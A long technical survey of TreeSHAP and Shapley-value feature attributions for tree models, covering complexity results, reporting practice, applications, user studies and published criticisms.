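The model that scores only fever is of this kind. Suppose the patient's record also lists 50 other symptoms, each either more common or less common in patients with a fever but otherwise unrelated to one another. This is a naive Bayes distribution. The marginal values are easy to compute because fever gets all the credit. The conditional values depend on the probability of a fever given each of the 2^50 possible sets of known symptoms. Each symptom provides evidence of a different strength, and the proof again uses the problem of splitting numbers into groups with equal sums.

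Conditional values are #P-hard to compute even when the averages use only the rows of an actual dataset, which has far fewer rows than there are possible combinations of values. Here v(S) is an average over the rows that match the patient on the features in S, and different subsets can select different rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the Shapley sum over all subsets is equivalent to a known #P-hard problem about logical formulas, in which each mismatch between a row and the patient becomes a condition.

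They conclude that, assuming P ≠ NP, no modification of the path-dependent algorithm can compute exact conditional values in polynomial time. The algorithm is fast because it computes a different quantity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes TreeSHAP as exact "for a specific form of value function".

### Sums of trees and votes of trees

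*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to marginal values and to more distributions. One is the hidden Markov model, in which the features form a sequence and depend on an unobserved state that changes along it. Independent features and the rows of a dataset are both special cases of this model.

| What the trees produce | Distribution of the features | Marginal values | Conditional values |
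|---|---|---|---|
| A sum or average | Independent | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| A sum or average | Rows of a dataset | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| A sum or average | Hidden Markov model | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| A class chosen by vote | Independent | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| A class chosen by vote | Rows of a dataset | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A class chosen by vote | Hidden Markov model | #P-hard | #P-hard |

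The background-data version of TreeSHAP already computes marginal Shapley values over the rows of a dataset. When the data distribution is a hidden Markov model, Marzouk and colleagues represent the trees, the distribution and the Shapley weights as automata that process one feature at a time. They combine the automata with one matrix multiplication per feature instead of summing over all possible rows. In principle, one could fit a hidden Markov model to the training data and average over it exactly, without sampling reference rows.

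Computing exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble that votes is intractable even with a single reference row. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into such an ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to yes/no variables satisfies all m conditions, each involving up to three of the variables.

- Each condition becomes a small tree that votes yes if the condition holds and an extra "switch" feature is on.
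- Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a majority requires all m of the first group to vote yes.
- The row being explained has every feature on, and the reference row has every feature off, so the hybrid rows cover every possible assignment.

Turning on the switch changes the ensemble's output only for assignments that solve the puzzle. The switch therefore has a positive SHAP value if and only if the puzzle has a solution. If the ensemble averaged its trees instead, one could compute SHAP values for each small tree separately, without having to solve the puzzle.

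*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines how the difficulty depends on the number of trees, assuming independent features. For any fixed number of trees, the computation time is polynomial in their size, but the exponent can grow with the number of trees. The paper's hardness result implies that this growth is probably unavoidable.

*Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, by Huang and Marques-Silva, refined several claims about which classifiers are easy or hard to explain. Marzouk and colleagues later generalised some of its conclusions about voting. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to more expressive models and distributions, and examines when parallel processors can speed up the calculation.

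All these hardness results concern the worst case as models grow. Brute force still works for a model with ten features, and exact computation may be easy for some large models. The practical lesson for ordinary tree ensembles is to explain the sum or average of the trees' outputs rather than the final class.

### What to report with SHAP values

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, and notes that the checklist is not an established standard. For TreeSHAP, the items would be roughly as follows.

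| Item | What to state for TreeSHAP |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model, its training data, and whether the values explain log-odds, a probability, a loss or a predicted quantity |
| Features | Any grouping of columns, and whether plots show signed or absolute values |
| Reference | The reference rows, how many there are and how they were chosen, or the cover counts |
| Value function | Path-dependent, marginal or conditional |
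| Computation | The algorithm and its settings |
| Properties | Which ones hold; the path-dependent version lacks implementation invariance |
| Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and estimated errors |
| Sanity check | Whether the values change when one randomises the model or shuffles the training labels |
| Evaluation | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
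| Known problems | For example, which features are strongly correlated |

The value function matters most for the patient with both symptoms because it determines whether cough, which the model doesn't use, gets 0 or 12. The choice of output also determines whether the values can be exact.

The checklist includes a TreeSHAP example for a boosted model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. The example uses marginal values with 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It lists the probability of default as the output and describes the method as "exact computation; no sampling error". This is too strong because the values for a boosted model's probabilities are approximate and the reference rows are only a sample. A better entry would name the approximation, estimate the sampling error, and state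 whether the software used all 1,000 rows.

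## What the values are used for and how they did in tests

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time, but TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain every row of a dataset. The result is a table the same shape as the data, where each entry is a feature's effect on that row's prediction. Analysts can plot or search this table like any other data. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) collected the main ways of using such tables and tried them on three medical datasets. The study is no longer recent, but it still illustrates each method well.

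### Plots with one dot per person

The mortality dataset has 79 features for each of 14,407 Americans. Doctors examined them between 1971 and 1974, and 4,785 had died by 1992. A boosted model predicts the log-hazard, the logarithm of a person's relative risk of death.

A bar chart of each feature's average absolute SHAP value ranks the features, but it can't distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few. A feature that changes the log-hazard by 1 for 2% of people and barely affects the rest has about the same average as one that changes it by 0.02 for everyone.

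A *summary plot* separates the two cases. Each feature has a line with one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low, and dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. In the mortality model, age mattered most, followed by sex. Being a man instead of a woman raised the log-hazard by about 0.6, as much as seven extra years of age. Blood protein ranked low on average, but Lundberg and colleagues found that a high level greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Nearly all of the rare, large effects raised the risk.

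A *dependence plot* shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value of blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Age, shown by the colour of the dots, explained most of this spread, because high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more in younger people. The older partial dependence plot draws only the average curve, so it hides such differences.

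Dependence plots can therefore distinguish models that give the same explanation for one patient. In Model A, fever gets 30 for a patient who also coughs but 10 for one who doesn't. In the additive model that also gave fever and cough 30 each, fever gets 30 for every patient who has it. Among patients with fever, a plot for fever would show two groups of dots for Model A and one for the additive model.

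Plotting interaction values instead of SHAP values isolates a single pair of features. For age and sex, this plot showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about 60. The ordinary summary plot only showed that men had a higher risk at any age.

### Clustering people by explanation

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues described "supervised clustering", which groups data points by their SHAP values instead of their raw features. Ordinary clustering requires choosing how many years of age count as much as one point of blood pressure. SHAP values remove the need for this choice because they all have the units of the model's output, and a feature that doesn't affect the prediction doesn't affect the clusters. Lundberg and colleagues tried the method with their income model on 2,000 people from a census dataset, and the resulting groups contained people with similar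 reasons for their predicted income.

One test compared SHAP with Saabas values by grouping data points with similar values, merging the groups step by step, and measuring how much of the variation in the model's output the group averages still explained. Groups based on SHAP values explained more, both for the census data and for a model of cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease. The comparison is fair, since both sets of values add up to the prediction. A comparison with ordinary clustering, which doesn't use the prediction, would be less fair.

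In the mortality data, the clusters included people with early high blood pressure and underweight women aged 25 to 35. For a model of kidney failure, Lundberg and colleagues reduced the SHAP values from 10,745 patient visits to two dimensions, one mostly reflecting urine measurements and the other blood measurements. People grouped by their SHAP values have similar reasons for their predictions, but they don't necessarily have the same subtype of a disease.

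### Finding faults in a deployed model

The background-data version can also divide a model's loss among the features, and plotting a feature's share over time shows whether the feature still helps the model.

Lundberg and colleagues tested SHAP values as a way to monitor a model in use, with hospital data on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, then simulated its use over the next three years. Two thirds of the way through the dataset, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall error, but it clearly changed the share of the loss due to the room 6 feature. One room affects only a small part of the total error, so ordinary variation between procedures can hide the fault.

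The plots also revealed two real problems that nobody had noticed. Soon after the simulated launch, the general anaesthesia feature caused a burst of errors, which the team traced to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the loss at first but increased it by the end, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

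With 2,185 features to watch, some plots will show changes by chance. The trend for atrial fibrillation is too strong to be explained by chance (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but weaker trends would need a correction for the number of plots. The method also needs the true outcomes. A hospital learns how long a procedure took on the same day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### The benchmark of 21 metrics

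The 2019 preprint compared TreeSHAP with other explanation methods on 21 metrics. Three measured running time, local accuracy and whether a method guarantees consistency. The other 18 tested whether a method could identify the features that matter to the model's output.

For example, one test gradually removes the features that supposedly raised a prediction the most and measures how far the prediction falls. A better explanation should make it fall faster. There are six such tests, since one can keep or remove the features with the most positive, most negative or largest absolute values. Each test has three versions, which replace a hidden feature with its average, with values from random training rows, or with an estimate based on the other features. The results are averages over 100 test rows for each of ten trained models.

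Lundberg and colleagues ran the benchmark on the kidney data and two synthetic datasets, testing eight explanation methods with single trees, random forests and boosted trees. TreeSHAP came first overall on all three datasets.

Part of this result follows from the design. Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and consistency by definition, so TreeSHAP was bound to score well on those two metrics. Six other metrics replace hidden features with values from random training rows. The background-data version of TreeSHAP averages over the same kind of replacement, which gives it an advantage on these metrics. The six metrics that estimate hidden features from the other features are more independent of TreeSHAP, although Lundberg and colleagues warn that methods can score better on them by giving credit to correlated features. The 2020 version dropped these six, leaving 15 metrics, and compared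 ten methods.

The benchmark is good evidence that TreeSHAP finds the features that change a model's output when replaced. An earlier test on airline tweets gave a similar result. For each of 2,928 tweets, Lundberg and colleagues took the word feature that a method identified as lowering the predicted sentiment the most, and replaced its value with the one from a random tweet. The predictions rose more when they used SHAP values to choose the feature than when they used any of four other methods. Neither test measures whether people understand a model better.

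### Two surveys on two-symptom trees

In the 2018 survey, Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 online participants to divide credit between two symptoms. Participants saw the tree of Model A and learned that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. The most common answer gave each symptom 30 of the 60 points, as the Shapley value does. Fewer participants gave more to fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas's method does.

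The 2019 survey had 33 participants and used four small trees that scored patients on fever and cough. A third symptom, headache, appeared in the patient's description but never affected the score. In one tree, each symptom added 2 points and having both added another 6, so a patient with both scored 10. Participants explained the scores of three patients per tree, 12 cases in all. The Shapley-based methods agreed with the participants' consensus in all 12, whereas Saabas's method differed considerably in several.

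These surveys support Shapley values over Saabas values, but they can't settle the other disputes about TreeSHAP. With two relevant features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical. The path-dependent, marginal and conditional rules also give the same answer, because the symptoms were independent. Agreeing with a division of credit on a tree with two tests is also much easier than reading an explanation of hundreds of trees.

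### Where people use TreeSHAP now

By 2020, the standard releases of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost included parts of the TreeSHAP software. Wettenstein and colleagues list applications in finance, medicine, ecology, environmental science, disaster prediction and law enforcement. They note that some users want to learn about the data as well as the model. Those users have more reason to consider conditional expectations, because marginal values describe only the model.

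Lending is a special case because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons for rejections. Lundberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no accepted standard for deriving these reasons from complex tree models. An obvious way to do so with SHAP values is to report the features that lowered the applicant's score the most.

The answer can depend on the reference rows, even for a very simple model. Suppose a credit score is the sum of points for income and points for payment history, and a rejected applicant has 30 for income and 10 for payment history.

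| Reference rows | Average for income | Average for payment history | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of payment history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | 30 | −15 | −20 |
| Approved applicants | 60 | 35 | −30 | −25 |

The main reason for the rejection is payment history in the first comparison and income in the second, so a lender has to decide which comparison to give the applicant.

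*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge several kinds of explanation against the requirements of the GDPR, the European data protection law. One expert said that SHAP explanations made the model understandable, but two others thought they might mislead, and several found the plots confusing. Some still thought that a customer could use the explanations to contest a decision, because they show where to ask further questions.

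### Using trees to explain other systems

One can also use TreeSHAP on a system that isn't a tree model by training trees to imitate it. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to work out how much each data contributor, such as an artist or a hospital, affects an image generator. The "features" are the contributors, and v(S) is the quality, or some other property, of the images when the generator has learned only from the contributors in S.

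Calculating v(S) directly means retraining the generator for every set, which took almost four hours per set on the smallest of three datasets. Lu and colleagues instead use the fully trained generator to produce only images that match the contributors in S, such as paintings in the style of certain artists. This took 11 minutes per set. After evaluating 600 to 800 sets, they train boosted trees to predict the result from the list of contributors. They then run the background-data version of TreeSHAP on those trees, with the row for no contributors as the only reference row. Every hybrid row is a possible set of contributors, so the usual objection that hybrid rows are unrealistic doesn't apply.

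TreeSHAP is exact for the trees, so all the error comes from the trees being an imitation and from the shortcut that avoids retraining. To measure this error, Lu and colleagues added up the values of the contributors in each new set and compared the totals with results from generators trained on those sets. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.80 across five measures. They were higher than for any other method tested, but some are too weak a basis for dividing payments fairly.

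A generator trained on skin images from ten hospitals had learned a false link between a patient's sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21. SurrogateSHAP traced most of the link to one hospital, whose images often showed body hair. Retraining without that hospital's images reduced the correlation to almost zero. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the explanation predicted the effect of changing the training data.

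*HyperSHAP* (2025) also applies Shapley values and interactions beyond individual predictions, to measure how much each training setting contributes to a model's performance.

### Dividing R² among the features

Average absolute SHAP values measure how much a feature moves the predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate. The *qshap* package (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore divides R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, among the features. It supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

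The method calculates the squared error with each set of known features, using the path-dependent rule, and gives each feature its Shapley share of the reduction. If the true outcomes equal the scores for the fever-first tree and the 100 patients with linked symptoms, the total squared error is 153,600 with nothing known, 51,200 with fever known, 80,000 with cough known, and 0 with both known. Adding fever reduces the error by 102,400 if it comes first and by 80,000 if it comes second. Fever's share is the average, 91,200, or 59% of the total, and cough gets the other 41%. The cough-first tree reverses these shares, so qshap also lacks implementation invariance.

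For one tree, expanding the square gives a feature's share for each row as

2 × (outcome) × (SHAP value) − (Shapley value of the squared prediction)

The last term takes the most computation because squaring a sum over L leaves produces a product for every pair of leaves. The calculation therefore takes on the order of L²·D² steps per tree and row. CatBoost's symmetric trees allow a shortcut, because all rows that reach the same leaf have the same values. With 100 such trees, Jiang and colleagues processed 100,000 rows in 0.14 seconds.

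For a boosted model, qshap takes the amount by which each tree reduces the error left by earlier trees and divides it among the features. This avoids comparing every pair of trees, but it treats the earlier trees as if all their features were known. If one tree tests only fever and a later one tests only cough, qshap assigns the squared-error term involving both trees entirely to cough. Dividing the error of the whole ensemble at once would split that term equally between the two features. The method is exact for this tree-by-tree division, which can depend on the order of the trees.

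In an example with 20,640 California districts, an XGBoost model of 50 shallow trees had an R² of 0.765. Median income accounted for 0.466 of this, category of distance from the ocean for 0.115, longitude for 0.067 and latitude for 0.059. The other five features together accounted for the remaining 0.057. These figures come from the rows used to train the model, so they may partly reflect overfitting. Running qshap on new data would avoid this.

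### Whether the displays improve decisions

Many people need help to read a SHAP plot. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a tool that adds text from a language model to the plots. In a small survey, one group rated the clarity of the plots at 1.55 on average without text, 2.64 with a generic explanation and 3.28 with one adapted to the context. Participants with expertise in the subject could read the plots without added text and preferred short explanations. These ratings measure how clear the display seemed, which may have little to do with how well people decide.

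Testing how explanations affect decisions is harder, partly because an explanation has little to add if the model is far better than the people using it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had this problem when it asked people to predict which students would drop out of university. People got just under 70% of the cases right and simple models more than 95%, so the researchers had to deliberately weaken their model to study the effect of SHAP explanations.

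The most detailed controlled experiment is in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky. The cases came from five datasets, including real financial transactions, and the models were logistic regression and LightGBM. Participants saw either no explanation or a bar chart with short written reasons, based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value. The explanations all had the same layout, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

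The table shows odds ratios for five of the eight versions. For correct decisions and confidence, 1 means no difference from showing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| How unknown features are filled in | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
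| Conditional expectation | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Fixed at the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Fixed at zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and none reliably saved time on the slowest cases. Several made participants more confident, but for the marginal expectation, which the background-data version of TreeSHAP uses, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the added confidence as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Higher confidence without higher accuracy suggests this bias but doesn't prove that people followed more wrong predictions.

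The experiment can't rule out moderate effects on accuracy. For the marginal expectation, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.53 to 1.09, so the odds of a correct decision could be anywhere from about 47% lower to 9% higher.

The study also didn't test TreeSHAP itself. To treat all eight versions alike, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the Shapley values. Its top feature matched that of a careful Kernel SHAP calculation in 80% of cases for the marginal expectation, but only 63% for the conditional expectation and 53% for a version based on counterfactual examples. Exact values might have helped participants more, but the conditional and counterfactual versions, which most often showed the wrong top feature, also raised confidence the most.

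## Whether the values explain the model: criticisms and replies

SHAP values can mislead even when they are computed exactly and with a suitable rule for unknown features. One cause is that the Shapley value reduces a model's behaviour to one number per feature. Another is that the values correctly describe a model that has fitted noise or relies arbitrarily on one of several similar features. Better training can fix only the second problem.

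### Importance and equal division

Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the axioms behind the Shapley value don't make it a measure of importance. They focus on additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They quote a game theory textbook's description of this axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", which are symmetry and the rule that a feature with no effect gets no credit. Without additivity, other ways of dividing the credit also satisfy the remaining axioms, such as splitting it equally among all features that have some effect.

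Equal division is a bad rule for an additive model. If fever adds 10 points and cough adds 30, it would give each 20. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some models that aren't additive, such as one that multiplies independent features that each average 0. The expected product stays at 0 until the last feature is known, so every feature gets an equal share, whatever its size. With two features worth 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5, even though raising the first by 1 adds only 0.1 to the product and raising the second by 1 adds 10.

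Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from consistency instead of additivity, so rejecting additivity isn't enough to reject the Shapley value. Equal division violates consistency. If cough's effect in the additive model fell from 30 points to 10, equal division would cut fever's share from 20 to 10, even though fever's own effect hadn't changed. Equal credit is also defensible for the product, because replacing either value with its average of 0 makes the product 0. SHAP values compare a feature's value with the reference values, so they can't show how the prediction responds to a small change in that feature.

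### What would change the prediction

A large SHAP value doesn't show that changing the feature would help. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a SHAP value of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but the person might conclude from the SHAP value that a higher x would raise it.

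The same problem occurs with yes/no features. Model A gives 80 points only to patients with both fever and cough. Suppose another model gives 80 points to patients with at least one symptom. The table compares a patient with both symptoms to a reference patient with neither.

| Patient with both symptoms | Both required (Model A) | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of fever | 40 | 40 |
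| SHAP value of cough | 40 | 40 |
| Change in score without the fever | −80 | 0 |
| Change in score without both symptoms | −80 | −80 |
| Joint effect of the two symptoms | 80 | −80 |

The two models have the same SHAP values, but removing the fever lowers the score by 80 in one and has no effect in the other. The interaction between the symptoms does distinguish them.

Anyone who has the model can change the input and run it again, and there are also methods designed for this purpose. *Counterfactual explanations* describe a change that would lead to a different outcome, and methods for *actionable recourse* consider only changes that the person could make. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do next needs one of these methods rather than a list of SHAP values.

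Reading SHAP values as causes of the real outcome is a more serious mistake. Suppose half the patients have an infection that always causes a fever and leads to complications in 80% of cases, while patients without the infection never have complications. The infection isn't in the records, so a model trained on them predicts a risk of 80% for patients with a fever and 0% for everyone else. For a patient with a fever, the SHAP value of fever is 40 percentage points. If a drug lowered every patient's temperature, the model's predicted risk would fall to 0%, but 80% of the infected patients would still have complications.

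In this example, the SHAP value accurately describes the model, and the model predicts accurately as long as nobody intervenes. No rule for dividing credit could reveal the infection from this data. Finding it would require an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

### The comparison behind the number

Research in social science suggests that people explain an event by contrasting it with one they expected. Kumar and colleagues therefore interpret SHAP values as explaining why a prediction differs from the average prediction. But the average may be a strange thing to expect. In Model A, the average score is 20, although every patient scores either 0 or 80. The background-data version allows a more natural contrast because the user can choose actual patients as reference rows.

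People also tend to prefer necessary causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings only if the temperature is in a certain range and they have at least one of two mutations. People would rather cite the temperature than either mutation, because a beetle can grow long wings without one of the mutations but not without the right temperature. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing credit among all three features.

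Calculating the Shapley values shows a smaller conflict. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a beetle at another temperature with neither, temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one sixth, which agrees with people's preference for citing the temperature. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and that mutation get half each, although people would still prefer to cite the temperature.

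The values also depend on which columns count as separate features. Suppose a second column in the data for Model A repeats whether the patient coughs. Under the conditional expectation, knowing either cough column reveals the other. For a patient with both symptoms, fever's value rises from 30 to 33.3, and the two cough columns get 13.3 each, or 26.7 together instead of 30. If a sensitive feature had a perfect proxy, auditors who counted both columns as features would get different results for the same model than auditors who counted only one.

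Treating the two columns as one feature restores the values of 30 and 30. Christopher Frye and colleagues instead average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up symmetry, and a column that copies another gets no credit. Both solutions require knowledge that isn't in the model.

Even data scientists often misread SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many participants misunderstood the SHAP package's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study, managers judged a model useful once they saw that some highly ranked features matched their expectations.

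### Irrelevant features with large values

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) judge SHAP values by a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

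Their main example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features. In medical terms, the model might flag patients who are unvaccinated and have exactly one of three symptoms. The patient in the example is unvaccinated and has no symptoms, so the model doesn't flag them. Having none of the symptoms guarantees this result whether or not the patient is vaccinated, so the three symptoms are relevant and vaccination status is irrelevant.

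When all 16 combinations are equally common, vaccination status has a SHAP value of 0.172 and each symptom has a value of −0.120. Vaccination status therefore has the largest absolute value, even though it is irrelevant. Correlation can't be the reason, because the features are independent.

One defence of the SHAP values is that their signs differ. The model flags three of the 16 combinations, and all three belong to unvaccinated patients. Learning that the patient is unvaccinated doubles the chance of a flag from 3/16 to 3/8, and the absence of symptoms then lowers it to 0. A positive value for vaccination status correctly describes the initial increase. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because vaccination status neither produces the prediction nor could change it. They also found cases in which an irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one with the same sign.

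They checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features except the two constant ones, which makes 65,534 functions and about a million predictions.

| Disagreement between relevance and SHAP values | Functions with at least one case | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
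| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages for functions are higher than those for predictions because each function has 16 predictions and is counted if the problem occurs in any of them. The census also gives every function equal weight, including erratic ones that training would rarely produce, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features.

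Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed", but changing only the value function fixes the example. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never creates this guarantee, so the feature's Shapley value is always zero. In the example, the three symptoms get ⅓ each and vaccination status gets 0. The disagreement therefore comes from using average predictions as the value function, not from the Shapley formula. Marques-Silva and Huang's own diagnosis supports this, since they suspect that the calculation includes sets of features that it shouldn't.

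This value function ignores probabilities, which is a serious disadvantage. A test result that lowers the chance of a disease from 50% to 1% gets no credit unless it helps to guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes a different measure of importance that is consistent with relevance. A logical explanation is better for a doctor who wants to know which facts are enough to settle a prediction, while average predictions are better for showing which facts made it more likely.

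### When one number per feature isn't enough

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as applying to every attribution method that is linear and locally accurate. If the models can be flexible enough, such a method may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

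For example, suppose two models score patients by temperature alone, and temperatures of 37, 38, 39 and 40 degrees are equally common. The first model gives these temperatures scores of 0, 0, 40 and 80, and the second gives them 80, 0, 40 and 0. Both models have an average score of 30, so temperature has a SHAP value of 10 in either model for a patient at 39 degrees. One more degree would raise that patient's score by 40 in the first model and lower it by 40 in the second. Someone who sees only the SHAP value therefore can't tell whether a higher temperature would raise or lower the score.

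Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rankings. A good ranking should put features that raise the prediction at the top and features that lower it at the bottom. They therefore look for the set of features S that maximises

½ × [v(S) − v(all features not in S)]

Their Proposition 1 states that, for any linear attribution method and any model with more than three features, there are two sets whose order on this measure can't be reliably determined from the attributions. For any test based on the attributions, the lowest probability of a correct answer when the first set is better and the lowest when it isn't add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

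The proof relies on how much information a linear method loses. With four features, the value function v has 16 values, which the method reduces to four numbers, so very different value functions must produce the same attributions.

For example, suppose Model C adds 90 points if a patient has all three of fever, cough and headache, and 20 points if the patient smokes. Model D adds 30 points for each symptom and 20 for smoking. The patient is a smoker with all three symptoms, and the reference patient is a non-smoker with none.

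| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each symptom | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP value of smoking | 20 | 20 |
| Measure for fever and cough | ½ × (0 − 20) = −10 | ½ × (60 − 50) = 5 |
| Measure for fever and smoking | ½ × (20 − 0) = 10 | ½ × (50 − 60) = −5 |

The better pair is fever and smoking in Model C, but fever and cough in Model D. The SHAP values are identical, so they can't show which pair is better.

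The proposition guarantees only that some comparisons fail, and failure requires interactions among at least three features. If a model has only main effects and pairwise interactions, the measure for any set is half the difference between the set's total SHAP value and the other features' total, because both the Shapley value and this measure split each pairwise term evenly between its two features. For trees of depth 2, every such comparison based on SHAP values is therefore correct. Li and colleagues' Proposition 2 also gives Shapley rankings a clear meaning for deeper trees, as the best rankings for a linear approximation of v.

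### Ranking features without linearity

Li and colleagues' alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, does not satisfy linearity. It starts by giving every feature a probability of ½ of being known, then adjusts these probabilities step by step to increase the measure above. A feature's score is the average, over the steps, of how strongly the measure responds to that feature's probability. After one step, the scores are the Banzhaf values. Each step takes on the order of L operations for a tree with L leaves. The final scores generally don't add up to the prediction.

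Li and colleagues evaluated rankings with two tests. The insertion test reveals features from the top of the ranking down and averages v over the steps, so a higher result is better. The deletion test reveals them from the bottom up, so a lower result is better. In Model C, the SHAP ranking puts the three symptoms before smoking, so v in the insertion test is 0, 0, 90 and 110, an average of 50. Putting smoking first would give 20, 20, 20 and 110, an average of 42.5. The SHAP ranking also does better on the deletion test, with 42.5 against 50, so a ranking that fails some comparisons of sets isn't necessarily bad.

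The experiments used single decision trees trained on nine public datasets, with 200 predictions for each. They compared TreeGrad-Ranker with the Banzhaf value, a greedy search, and nine variants of the Shapley value, including the standard one, that give different weights to small and large sets. The paper's abstract describes TreeGrad-Ranker as significantly better on both tests, but the results section describes it as significantly better on insertion and "competitive" on deletion. None of the nine Shapley variants was reliably the best on both tests.

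The comparison favours TreeGrad-Ranker because the method optimises a measure that Li and colleagues chose for its close relation to the two tests, and because it uses the same path-dependent v. The trees were 10 to 50 levels deep, which is deep enough to allow complex interactions that SHAP values can't represent. Further experiments used boosted models with only five trees each, at the same depths. The results therefore may not apply to a typical boosted model with hundreds of shallow trees.

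### How boosting can favour one of several similar features

Many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect". Vidal and Ferry treat it as an opportunity to choose a simpler or fairer model, but it also means that the explanation of a prediction can depend on arbitrary choices made during training.

Caraker and colleagues argue that boosting makes this worse. When several features carry nearly the same information, tiny differences determine which one the first tree uses. They say the errors left for later trees to correct then slightly favour that feature, so it accumulates more and more of the credit. They call this *first-mover bias*.

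The theoretical argument isn't obvious, because using a feature removes more of its own signal from the remaining errors than of a similar feature's, which should help the other feature. The experimental evidence is stronger. Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As a single model added trees, the top feature's share of its group's credit grew steadily. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

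They also used the average rank correlation to measure how well feature rankings agreed across 50 repetitions. The table compares a single tuned model, a single model with about 15,000 trees, and two ways of averaging SHAP values over independently trained models. One trains the same model with different random seeds. The other, called DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps up to 30 that are accurate and use different features, and averages their SHAP values, which are computed using background data.

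| Data | One tuned model | One very large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, non-linear, correlation 0.95 | 0.801 | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.884 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
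| Breast cancer | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.925 |

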